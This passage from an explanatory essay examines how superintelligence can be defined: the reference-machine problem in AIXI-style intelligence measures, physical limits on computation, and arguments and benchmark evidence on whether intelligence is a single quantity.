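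One could object that these machines are contrived. Legg and Hutter acknowledged in 2007 that changing the machine can change how agents rank. They suggested allowing only simple machines, with few internal states and symbols, and expected that switching between these would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. They may well be right, since a machine with a built-in instruction for Trap does look peculiar, but nobody has proved it, and there is no agreed definition of a natural machine.

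In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify natural universal machines as those that the others could imitate with short programs, but the probabilities he needed turned out not to exist. Another proposal is to accept only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, with short programs. This leaves open which machine should be the standard, and it excludes fewer machines than one might hope. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, a dogmatic machine with *ε* at 0.001 needs only about ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. When the standard machine imitates the dogmatic one, much of the program is a description of the policy, which is very short if the policy is to do nothing.

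Two papers from 2026 address this problem. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* concludes that if some class of machines is especially suitable for learning from data, it cannot be one that allows arbitrary weights. This rules out some classes but doesn't identify a suitable one. *Artificiality's First Exam* proposes using a language model as the reference machine. Things people often write about would then tend to have short descriptions, which might make the scores more useful to us. Using a language model would also bring back the human bias that Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid.

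Some critics reject the preference for simplicity altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but not the appeal to Occam's razor. Without that appeal, the weights have no justification, whichever machine is used to define them.

### Fewer tasks, or more exploration

Another option is to drop most of the environments. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on the energy efficiency of AI, replaces the infinite sum with a finite list of weighted tasks. The resulting score is computable and doesn't depend on a reference machine. But someone has to choose the tasks and weights, as with definitions based on "most tasks". Genewein and colleagues consider limiting the environments to tasks of current and future human interest. They note that a strict limit would invalidate many of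 AIXI's guarantees, and that giving such tasks more weight instead amounts to choosing a different reference machine.

More exploration can overcome a bad prior. The computer scientist Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp, which adds periods of deliberate exploration to AIXI's method. With any reference machine and in every computable environment, the average gap between BayesExp's expected future reward and the best possible at that point shrinks towards zero.

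This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because "the best available" depends on where the agent has ended up. An agent that falls into a pit it can't escape meets the guarantee by doing as well as anything can in that pit. BayesExp also has to try actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. In Trap, for example, pressing the right button once to see what happens loses the prize for good.

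### Agents that belong to the world

AIXI considers only environments that a computer could simulate, whatever weights it assigns them. No computer can simulate AIXI, so a world that contains a second AIXI is not among its hypotheses, and the theorem that its predictions become accurate doesn't apply there. AIXI also treats itself as separate from its environment, while any real agent runs on hardware that is part of the world and that the world can damage.

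Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't work because when one agent takes the other's policy into account, its own best policy may change. The other agent then has to account for that change, which may change its policy too, and so on. The set of hypotheses must already include agents that reason about that same set.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) constructs such a set, building on earlier work on "reflective oracles". A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. This can lead to a paradox, because a program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will print 1 with a probability above one half, and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no at random, with equal probability. The program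 then prints 1 exactly half the time, so neither answer is wrong.

With this device, or a related one they introduce, an agent can treat itself as part of the world and predict its own actions along with everything else. Two such agents can then learn to predict each other accurately, which is not guaranteed for two AIXI agents.

The extension fills the gap in AIXI's hypotheses, but Meulemans and colleagues list the problems it leaves open. The agents are still uncomputable, and they must all consult the same oracle. Definitions that use Solomonoff's prior still depend on the reference machine. Dogmatic priors may even do more harm, because an agent that predicts its own behaviour can treat departing from a policy as evidence that it is in a bad world.

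AIXI is a coherent notion once somebody fixes a reference machine, and its score is then an upper bound for every possible agent. Nobody knows how far this bound is above human performance, because nobody can compute AIXI's score and nobody has measured a person's score on the same scale. There is also no evidence that people could build a system that comes near the bound. The approximations that follow the theory most closely play simple games, and much more capable AI systems draw little on it. An agent close to the bound might need more energy, space or time than physics allows.

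## What physics allows

AIXI's definition leaves out energy, space and time. Physically limited capability is the most any system could do with given amounts of energy, space, time and matter. Physics sets fairly firm numerical limits on how much such a system could compute, but it settles much less about what that computation could achieve.

### Limits on energy, speed, memory and distance

Computers need energy partly because they erase information. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This is because the basic laws of motion never merge two different states into one. If a computer resets a bit to 0 whatever it was before, the difference between the two cases has to remain somewhere else, usually in the random motion of nearby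 molecules, which is heat. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A machine running on 20 watts, the brain's power, could therefore erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Chilling a computer in a room at 300 kelvin doesn't reduce the minimum energy needed to erase information. This follows from *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025), which combines Landauer's formula with the energy used for cooling. At 3 kelvin, each erasure releases a hundredth as much heat, but even a perfect refrigerator uses 99 joules to remove each joule, which cancels the saving exactly. A computer in deep space would keep the saving because its surroundings are already at about 3 kelvin.

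Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. John von Neumann wrongly guessed in the 1950s that every logical operation must dissipate this minimum energy. NOT, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses no information, because the input can be worked out from the output. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that any computation can be done in reversible steps like this. In practice, computers make errors, and removing them erases bits.

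A separate law limits speed. To perform an operation, a system has to change into a clearly distinguishable state. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that this change takes a quantum system with average energy *E* at least π*ħ*/(2*E*) seconds, where *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. The system can therefore perform at most 2*E*/(π*ħ*) operations a second. Hans Bremermann had already proposed a limit of *mc*²/(2π*ħ*) bits a second for a machine of mass *m*, where *c* is the speed of light. For one kilogram, that is 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits a second. Critics objected that he had misread the uncertainty principle, but the Margolus–Levitin limit is only four times higher when *E* = *mc*².

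Jacob Bekenstein's bound limits memory. A sphere of radius *R* that contains energy *E* can hold at most 2π*RE*/(*ħc* ln 2) bits. For one kilogram of matter in a one-litre sphere, the limit is 1.6 × 10⁴² bits.

Finally, no signal travels faster than light, which moves at 3 × 10⁸ metres a second. A message needs at least a third of a nanosecond to cross a ten-centimetre computer and nearly 17 minutes to cross one as wide as the Earth's orbit. A signal could make the round trip across the larger machine at most about 43 times a day.

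### A one-kilogram computer

Seth Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) applies these limits to an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. It contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, by *E* = *mc*², so it could perform up to 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Its memory would be about 2 × 10³¹ bits by Lloyd's estimate. That is far below Bekenstein's bound, which Lloyd calculates only a black hole reaches.

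To use all of its energy, the laptop would have to turn its matter into radiation at about 600 million degrees. Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. The laptop could tolerate fewer than one error in 10¹⁰ operations without overheating. Even at that rate, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd also describes a less extreme computer, made of ordinary matter, that stores one bit on each of its 10²⁵ atomic nuclei and could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. Reading out that memory through one channel at 10¹² bits a second would take about 300,000 years.

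These figures are derived from theory, and only part of that theory has been demonstrated in practice. Single quantum logic gates in laboratories already switch as fast as the Margolus–Levitin limit allows for the tiny energies they use. Nobody has built a computer that computes with more than a minute share of its mass-energy, and Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will. Gravity may also lower the limit. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* calculates a thousandfold reduction if the operations run in parallel, and a billionfold reduction if they run one after another. A full theory of quantum gravity, which physicists still lack, could change the figures again.

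### The room above the brain

Measuring how far brains and chips are from these limits requires a common unit, usually the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is a single sum or product of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than thirty experts and found it plausible that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOPs a second are enough to do what the brain does. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough, given the right software, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ are needed.

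Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses a figure of about 10¹³ FLOPs per joule for chips. This is over a hundred times the efficiency of the Frontier supercomputer, partly because AI chips use numbers with fewer bits.

| | FLOPs a second |
|---|---|
| Current AI chips on 20 watts | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Enough to match the brain, by Carlsmith's range | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
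| Landauer's limit on 20 watts, at ten erasures per FLOP | 7 × 10²⁰ |

The last row depends on how many bits a chip erases per FLOP. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes in 16 bits and gives out 8, so a chip that discards the inputs loses about 8 bits. Forethought rounds this up to ten to allow for intermediate steps. With 64-bit numbers the loss would be much larger, and with reversible circuits it could be close to zero. Counting each erasure as one FLOP would raise the limit from the table's 700,000 brains' worth of computing to seven million, at 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second per brain.

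Counting a chip's switches can mislead even more. Carlsmith's example is Nvidia's V100, which has 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and a clock that ticks about 10⁹ times a second. At one operation per transistor per tick, that would be 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 200,000 times the FLOPs the chip actually performs. Counting synaptic events may overestimate the brain's computation in the same way.

On these figures, a 20-watt AI chip already falls within the range estimated for the brain. Matching the brain's abilities would also take enough memory, fast enough connections to that memory, and the right program. The brain may do far less than is physically possible with 20 watts. Even if matching it takes 10¹⁷ FLOPs a second, Landauer's limit allows 7,000 times as many at 20 watts.

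### How far computing could grow

Forethought measures the remaining room in "effective compute", which counts better software as if it were extra hardware. Halving the computation a program needs for the same result doubles effective compute.

| Source of growth | Possible increase |
|---|---|
| Better software | 10¹² |
| More efficient chips | 10⁶ |
| More chips, powered by sunlight on Earth | 10⁵ |
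| More chips, powered by all the Sun's light | 10¹⁴ |

Multiplying these factors gives an increase of about 10²³ times with energy captured on Earth and about 10³² times with the Sun's entire output. Forethought calls its work a rough research note, and some of the estimates are better supported than others.

The chip estimate is the gap between 10¹³ FLOPs per joule and Landauer's limit of 3 × 10¹⁹. The estimate for production on Earth assumes that AI could use 100 times its present share of electricity and that solar power could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Both estimates are reasonable upper limits, but neither shows that anyone would pay for the machines.

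The software estimate comes from comparing AI training with human learning, not from physics. Forethought estimates that a person learns everything they know with about 10²⁴ FLOPs, and guessed, before OpenAI had released GPT-6, that training it would take 10²⁹. If a FLOP were equally useful in both, software could become 10⁵ times more efficient just by matching human learning. Better data and better algorithms than the brain's might multiply that by another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, giving a total of 10⁹ to 10¹⁵, with 10¹² in the middle on a log scale. A finite computer can run only finitely many programs, so there must be a best one for any given task, but nobody knows how good it is.

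Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute now grows about tenfold a year. At that rate it would reach Forethought's limit for Earth in 23 years. But part of the growth comes from spending that rises 2.5-fold a year, and 23 more years of that would multiply spending by 1.4 billion, so growth will almost certainly slow long before it reaches the physical limit.

Present chip designs may stop becoming more efficient long before they reach Landauer's limit. Forethought cites an estimate that their efficiency can rise only 200-fold. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Tim Dettmers goes further and bases his doubts about human-level AI on "the physical reality of computation". In Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Dan Fu answers the claim of a hardware wall by pointing out that AI developers leave much of the computing power of existing chips unused. Landauer's limit can't settle this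 dispute because current technology is still far from it.

### When more computation doesn't help

A large increase in computing need not bring a large increase in what a system can do. Toby Ord (2026) uses reliability as an example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A system that fails at one task in a hundred completes about a hundred tasks between failures. If engineers cut the failures to one in a million, that interval grows 10,000-fold, but the success rate rises only from 99 to 99.9999 per cent. Ord also doubts that unlimited computing would make current systems good at everything. Much recent progress comes from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, and performance may level off on other tasks.

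Physics also limits how far ahead a chaotic system can be predicted, because small errors grow exponentially. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) uses the weather as an example, where simulations more than about ten days ahead do worse than historical averages. If errors doubled every two days, instruments a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement would add only 20 more. Quantum uncertainty sets a minimum error, so no amount of computing can extend the forecast indefinitely.

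*You can't predict a game of pinball* gives an example where the floor matters surprisingly soon. If each bounce off a pin multiplies an error by ten, an uncertainty the width of an atom grows to a centimetre in eight bounces. Good players improve by keeping the ball where they can still control it, away from the pins.

A superintelligence could use the same tactic. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a forum copy of Heninger and Johnson's post, replies that a capable system would make plans that don't depend on unpredictable things. For example, an engineer can design a sea wall using the statistics of storms, without knowing when the next one will come. Heninger and Johnson agree that statistics are often predictable, though in some chaotic systems they also shift unpredictably. Chaos therefore limits particular forecasts but still leaves a lot of room for a system to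 plan better than people do.

Missing data is harder to overcome. In *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Reginald Raye points out that most traces of the past are permanently lost and that some causal questions cannot be answered from observations alone. If people who take a vitamin are healthier, the vitamin may be helping them, or healthy people may be more inclined to take it. A billion medical records may not show which explanation is right, but a trial that randomly assigns the vitamin to a few thousand people can. The trial takes as long as the vitamin takes to work, though, and by Amdahl's law that wait limits how much the whole project can be sped up. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* accepts that automated research could plausibly produce AI systems far better than human experts, but questions whether a shortage of able workers is the main constraint on technological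 progress.

The computing needed to solve some problems also grows faster than any computer's capacity can. Suppose the only way to solve a puzzle with *n* yes-or-no choices is to try all 2ⁿ combinations. Forethought's 10²³-fold increase in computing would let a machine handle 76 more choices. Lloyd's laptop, testing one combination per operation for a year, could handle 193 choices in total.

Nobody has proved that important practical problems are this hard. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which means that for some puzzles with easily checked answers, every method of finding the answers becomes impractically slow as the puzzles grow. The Exponential Time Hypothesis is the stronger conjecture that the time needed to solve a standard family of logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Genewein and colleagues report that AI systems have produced candidate refutations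 of it. Even proven limits of this sort usually concern the worst cases, and an approximate answer can be good enough, as when delivery firms plan good routes without finding the shortest ones.

### What the limits rule out

Genewein and colleagues sort the limits on any ASI into six kinds:

| Kind of limit | What an ASI could not do |
|---|---|
| Fundamental physics | Exceed the bounds on energy, speed, memory and signals |
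| Real time | Hurry an experiment that it cannot simulate precisely enough |
| Physical manipulation | Produce every arrangement of matter that logic permits, or build things instantly |
| Ignorance | Predict or control everything from incomplete and imprecise measurements |
| Complexity | Solve the worst cases of hard problems quickly |
| Logic | Work out, for every program, whether it will ever stop |

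They add that this list rarely settles whether an ASI could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing. Nothing in the table rules that out. The hydra, a small freshwater animal, shows almost no sign of ageing in laboratories, so ageing is not physically inevitable for every animal. But that doesn't show that anyone could stop ageing in people.

*Superintelligence as Mathematical Abstraction* (2026) draws the much stronger conclusion that superintelligence is coherent as mathematics but physically unrealisable, because of thermodynamics, information theory and combinatorial explosion (the rapid growth in the number of possibilities to search). These are good reasons to reject the physical possibility of an agent with unlimited resources. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) points out that any real agent has finite memory, computing power and connection to the world, and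 that an unbounded agent would need infinite energy. AIXI is an unbounded agent, because it considers every computable environment.

The argument doesn't apply to definitions that compare a machine with people. The brains of 20,000 experts run on 400 kilowatts. A machine as efficient as those brains and ten times as fast would need about four megawatts, which a single data centre can supply. All 8 billion human brains together use about 160 gigawatts, roughly a third of average US electricity output. Thermodynamics permits that much thinking, because people are already doing it. Combinatorial explosion rules out trying every possibility, but human researchers don't do that either. These limits would rule out every system that could outdo a large research group only if physics allowed little more than people already achieve, and nobody has shown that it does.

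### The best machine for what?

Lloyd's calculations show that physics doesn't define a single most capable machine, even one that nobody could build. Spread over a litre, his one-kilogram computer has a huge memory, but each bit can flip about 10¹⁰ times while a signal crosses the machine, so its parts have to work almost independently. Compressed into a black hole, it would perform just as many operations a second, and a signal could cross it in about a fifth of the time that a bit takes to flip. But it would hold only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits and would evaporate within about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds. The litre-sized computer is better for work that divides into many separate parts, while the black hole is better for a short chain of steps that each depend on the last.

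"As capable as physics allows" has no definite meaning until someone specifies both a task and the resources. A machine running on 20 watts at room temperature can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. In chess, no machine can do better than perfect play, however much computing power it has. Nobody knows how well the best possible machine would do at curing ageing with the energy and materials of one laboratory.

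## The view that intelligence is not one quantity

"As capable as physics allows" has no definite meaning until someone names a task, and some critics raise the same objection to comparing people with machines far below any physical limit. If a machine is better than people at proving theorems but worse at calming a frightened child, it is more intelligent than they are only if proving theorems counts for more. If reasonable people can weigh these abilities differently and reach opposite answers, "more intelligent than humans" has no settled meaning.

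### The ladder of minds

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) develop this objection against what they call the linear model, which ranks all intelligent beings, at least roughly, on a single scale. The usual sequence from narrow AI to AGI to superintelligence assumes such a scale, as does Bostrom's account of a system that reaches the human baseline, then matches all of humanity, then far surpasses it.

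Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that "human level" is a poor mark on any scale, partly because it shifts. People once regarded chess as a summit of the intellect, and changed their minds when machines mastered it. That is a problem with how people use the term, and anyone can avoid it by keeping to a fixed list of tasks. The term's vagueness is harder to fix. Someone could list every type of task, weight each one and calculate that a system has an intelligence of 3.56, but another list with other weights would be about as plausible and give a very different number. Chilson and Schwitzgebel also suspect that the standard is unprincipled, because it favours whatever humans do well. Apes also solve varied problems, but nobody uses them as the standard for general intelligence.

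Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that a single capacity lies behind every kind of performance. If one did, it would determine the right weights. Working out the shapes and positions of objects on a cluttered table takes very complex processing, but it has no obvious connection with solving verbal puzzles. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. This is close to the idea behind the Legg–Hutter score, except that they think no set of weights is the correct one.

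The technology writer Kevin Kelly also argues against treating intelligence as one quantity in The Technium's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He challenges anyone to rank eight animals by intelligence, among them an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a squirrel. A squirrel, he writes, can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. A better-documented example is Clark's nutcracker, a bird that finds thousands of its buried seed stores months later. Kelly concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. That goes too far, because some animals may be comparable even if all eight can't be ranked, and few people would doubt that a gorilla is more intelligent than a clam.

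### Strange and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel contrast "familiar" minds, which work like ours, with "strange intelligence", which can combine superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make. For example, in 2023 an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a program that was stronger than any professional, by using a weakness that another program had found. Strangeness comes in degrees and depends on who is judging. To us, an octopus is stranger than a dog, and AI is stranger than either.

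If intelligence is not one quantity, a mistake no person would make doesn't show that a system is far below human level, as it would on the linear model. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that an image classifier that takes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, as people do for optical illusions. Success on one test doesn't show that a system has other abilities, either. IQ tests may predict other abilities in people, but that correlation comes from studying one species and may not hold for chatbots.

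In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider applies a similar idea to the order in which AI systems might develop. She calls current chatbots "savant systems" because they can write ten pages in seconds but also make up facts. They are general in that they work across many subjects, but they are not "strict AGI", her term for a system whose cognitive behaviour matches that of a normal human. To become strict AGI, a chatbot would have to lose the abilities in which it already exceeds people, and no developer has a reason to remove them. Superintelligence could therefore be developed without a humanlike machine coming first, and people waiting for such a machine as a warning would miss its arrival.

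Schneider's argument is compatible with superintelligence being a clear notion. She describes a superintelligent system as one that outsmarts people in every way, which doesn't require averaging different abilities.

### Whether people are general

Some critics go further and deny that even humans have general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, give the example of Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever but is bad at chess compared with programs that are not especially hard to write. They think our intelligence seems general to us only because we cannot see what we are unable to do.

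Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk objected in December 2025 that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They argued that the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that with finite time, memory and attention, people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. Each side has a point, but neither point helps much in judging how general human intelligence is. A home computer from the 1980s could also compute anything computable with enough time and memory, so this kind of generality doesn't distinguish people from simple machines. And most possible problems are patternless tables of inputs and outputs that nobody will ever need to solve.

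Goldfeder and colleagues want to replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence". Such a system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that they can't do. They propose measuring it by how fast it learns new skills. This avoids testing an endless list of skills one by one, but the skills still have to be weighted. If one system learns chess in an hour and Portuguese in a month, and another does the reverse, neither is the faster learner until somebody decides how much each skill counts. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open what makes a task useful.

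The AI researcher François Chollet argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that general intelligence is a matter of degree and depends on a chosen range of tasks. He compares it with physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and sit-ups alike, so tests would reveal a general factor of fitness, but no one is fit enough to survive on the surface of Venus. Human thinking has similar limits. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a page, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point next. Chollet accepts that engineers might build systems that generalise better than people across the whole human range of tasks, which would satisfy many definitions of superintelligence.

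Chollet had been more sceptical in a 2017 essay, which argued that an octopus's intelligence is specialised for being an octopus and a human's for being human. It said that a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky answers that being human is a much more general problem than being an octopus, since people have walked on the Moon. He adds that people could probably learn to steer an octopus-shaped robot from a console, just as they learned to fly aeroplanes.

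### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

Chollet, in his essay, and Goldfeder and colleagues both appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorems show that any two search methods do equally well on average across all possible problems, if every problem counts equally.

An example with three coin tosses shows why. There are eight possible sequences. Two forecasters both guess heads first, but after that one always predicts that the last result will repeat and the other that it will change. Over the eight sequences, each averages 1.5 correct guesses. So does every other forecaster, because after any history, half of the sequences that fit it have heads next and half have tails.

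The result depends on all sequences being equally likely. In such a world, a thousand heads in a row would tell you nothing about the next toss. Our world has regularities, and Yudkowsky uses coin tosses to show how one method can be more general than another in a world like that:

- A fixed rule gives heads a probability of 0.73 on every toss. It is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and useless for most others.
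- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. It almost matches the fixed rule after a couple of hundred tosses of that coin, and it can learn any other bias too.
- A person can also spot that heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, and then predict nearly every toss. Laplace's rule would only settle on a probability of one third for heads.

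Each method performs slightly worse than the narrower one where the narrower one is strongest, and much better elsewhere. Yudkowsky calls this ordering informal, but it is enough to give "more general" a meaning.

The theorems prove that no method is best regardless of the problem, which agrees with Leike and Hutter's result that no agent dominates another across all computable environments. A specialist does no better than any other method when performance is averaged over all problems, so the theorems don't favour specialists, although Goldfeder and colleagues use them that way. Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost nothing for each. This is a good objection to aiming at every computable task, but most definitions of superintelligence require only the limited range of tasks that people can do.

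By the average the theorems use, people also do no better than octopuses. If that ruled out machines being more intelligent than people in any useful sense, it would also rule out people being more intelligent than octopuses.

### Three systems and four abilities

A small example shows how much overall scores depend on the weights. Three systems are scored out of 100 on four abilities. The last two columns give their overall scores, first with equal weights and then with weights of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, in the order of the ability columns.

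| System | Mathematics | Programming | Negotiation | Visual reasoning | Equal weights | Unequal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 40 | 30 | 60 | 71 |
| B | 50 | 60 | 80 | 70 | 65 | 61 |
| C | 95 | 85 | 85 | 75 | 85 | 88 |

B scores higher than A with equal weights, but lower when mathematics and programming count for more. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right about this pair. The question of which is more intelligent has no answer unless we say for what purpose.

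C comes first in both columns, and would do so with any other weights. If the weights are *w*₁ to *w*₄, C's lead over A is

5*w*₁ + 5*w*₂ + 45*w*₃ + 45*w*₄.

The weights add up to 1 and none is negative, so the lead is at least 5. The same reasoning gives C a lead of at least 5 over B. C dominates both systems, meaning it is at least as good on every ability and better on some.

Dominance doesn't require an average. C stays ahead under any rule that rewards improvement in each ability, including one that heavily penalises a single serious weakness. It also stays ahead if the examiners stretch or squeeze the marks for mathematics, as long as they keep them in the same order. But the size of C's lead depends on the weights. C leads A by 25 points with equal weights and by 17 with the other weights, and the lead could range from 5 to 45.

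### Which notions dominance rescues

A machine that is better than every person at every cognitive task would be more intelligent than people on any reasonable weighting of the tasks. The superhuman general AI that Morris and colleagues describe is close to this. The definitions based on groups can also compare the machine's result with the group's on each task. Even superhuman adaptable intelligence requires a system that can exceed humans at each task once it has adapted.

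Most definitions require superiority only at "virtually all" tasks, so they need some weights, though not precise ones. Suppose a machine leads people by *d* points on most tasks and trails them by *e* points on the exceptions, and that the points are comparable. Its average is higher as long as the exceptions have less than *d*/(*d* + *e*) of the weight. With a lead of 30 and a deficit of 60, they must have less than a third. The word "greatly" in Bostrom's definition is vague but serves some purpose, because a machine with a large lead can have more weaknesses and still have the higher average.

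Dominance doesn't help define "overall human level". A system that is far better than people at some things and far worse at others neither dominates them nor is dominated by them, and it would mean little if its average happened to equal the human one. Dominance also doesn't help with definitions that depend on the size of a lead, such as the AI Futures Project's requirement that an ASI be twice as far above the best human as that person is above the median professional.

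Near-dominance between minds exists. A healthy adult is better than a typical five-year-old at almost every mental task, with a few exceptions such as picking up the accent of a new language. No known mind has that advantage over healthy adults, and the example doesn't show that one could.

Kelly predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better". This forecast makes sense only if we understand what doing everything better would be. He argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a mind that does everything cannot match specialists. He points out that after two centuries of industry, no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly argue that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry.

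But a superintelligence has to beat people, so it can be worse than the best specialised machine at a given task. A modern phone is worse than a professional camera, but it is better than the cameras, calculators and road maps that most families owned in 1990. Programs are easier to combine than cranes and sewing machines. A data centre can use a million times as much power as a brain, and could hold a thousand specialist programs and another that sends each task to the right one. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that such routing can match a specialist's performance. Anyone who judges by results would count the whole collection as one system.

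Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as AI has a different architecture. That difference is a good reason to expect different weaknesses, but AI might be above human level even where it is weakest. Chess engines work nothing like a grandmaster's brain, and they outplay grandmasters in openings, middlegames and endings.

Dominance is also too strict a test for some purposes. People without notebooks do not dominate nutcrackers, yet the birds' fate depends far more on people than people's fate depends on the birds. In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky makes the same point about octopuses, which have no nuclear weapons, and he is happy for Chollet to call that gap something other than intelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to discuss power instead.

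### Whether test scores reveal a single scale

The weights would matter less if abilities rose and fell together, as they largely do in people. The psychologist Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. One weighted sum of the scores typically captures 40 to 60 per cent of the variation between people (Krakauer 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Psychologists call this the general factor, or *g*. It helps predict school results and job performance, and different sets of tests yield almost the same *g*.

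The correlations between test scores are good evidence that people can be ranked roughly, but their cause is uncertain. A single capacity, such as faster neural processing, might improve every score. Or each test might draw on many separate processes, some of which it shares with other tests. The English psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that such overlaps could produce a general factor without any general ability. Either way, the correlations hold among people, who all have much the same kind of brain, so they don't imply that a machine's abilities will go together in the same way.

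AI models also have a general factor. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac found one that accounted for 66 per cent of the variation across 591 models, which made it stronger than the one in people. They declined to call it artificial general intelligence, partly because the tests were so alike. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a factor that accounted for 75 per cent of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks, and likewise warns that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, so the similarity of the tests does not fully explain the general factor.

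Scores on different AI benchmarks are correlated partly because newer models are better at most things. Similarly, running speed, vocabulary and arithmetic would be strongly correlated among children aged four to fourteen, because older children are better at all three. In Krakauer's data, one factor explains 90 per cent of the variation across 19 models and five benchmarks, and 77 per cent after he removes the trend over time.

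Researchers disagree about whether one factor is enough. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found several factors, including one for language modelling. Krakauer finds that the main factor's share fell from 92 per cent among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The later group contains only four models, so the fall may only reflect which models he had data for.

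Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* sets out two explanations for the general factor in AI. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Both worlds would produce similar benchmark scores. Epoch AI also found a weaker second factor, on which Anthropic's Claude models scored highest. Models that scored high on it tended to be good at carrying out tasks on a computer and weak at vision and advanced mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not also made its models exceptional at mathematics, which is slight evidence for the contingent world.

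A scale that ranks AI models against one another may not be able to rank people alongside them. Most people easily solve visual puzzles that defeat many models, but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions that the same models answer well. A single score can't reflect both results, because it would have to place people both above and below the same models.

### Rankings without a unit

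Even a reliable ranking does not show how far apart two systems are. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) makes this case against the usual graphs of AI progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines many benchmarks by assuming that a model's score on each one is

σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* the benchmark's difficulty, *α* how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. If *α* is 1, a score of 88 per cent puts a model two units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 27 per cent puts it one unit below. The two models are three units apart, but only because of the curve that Epoch AI chose. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well and give different distances.

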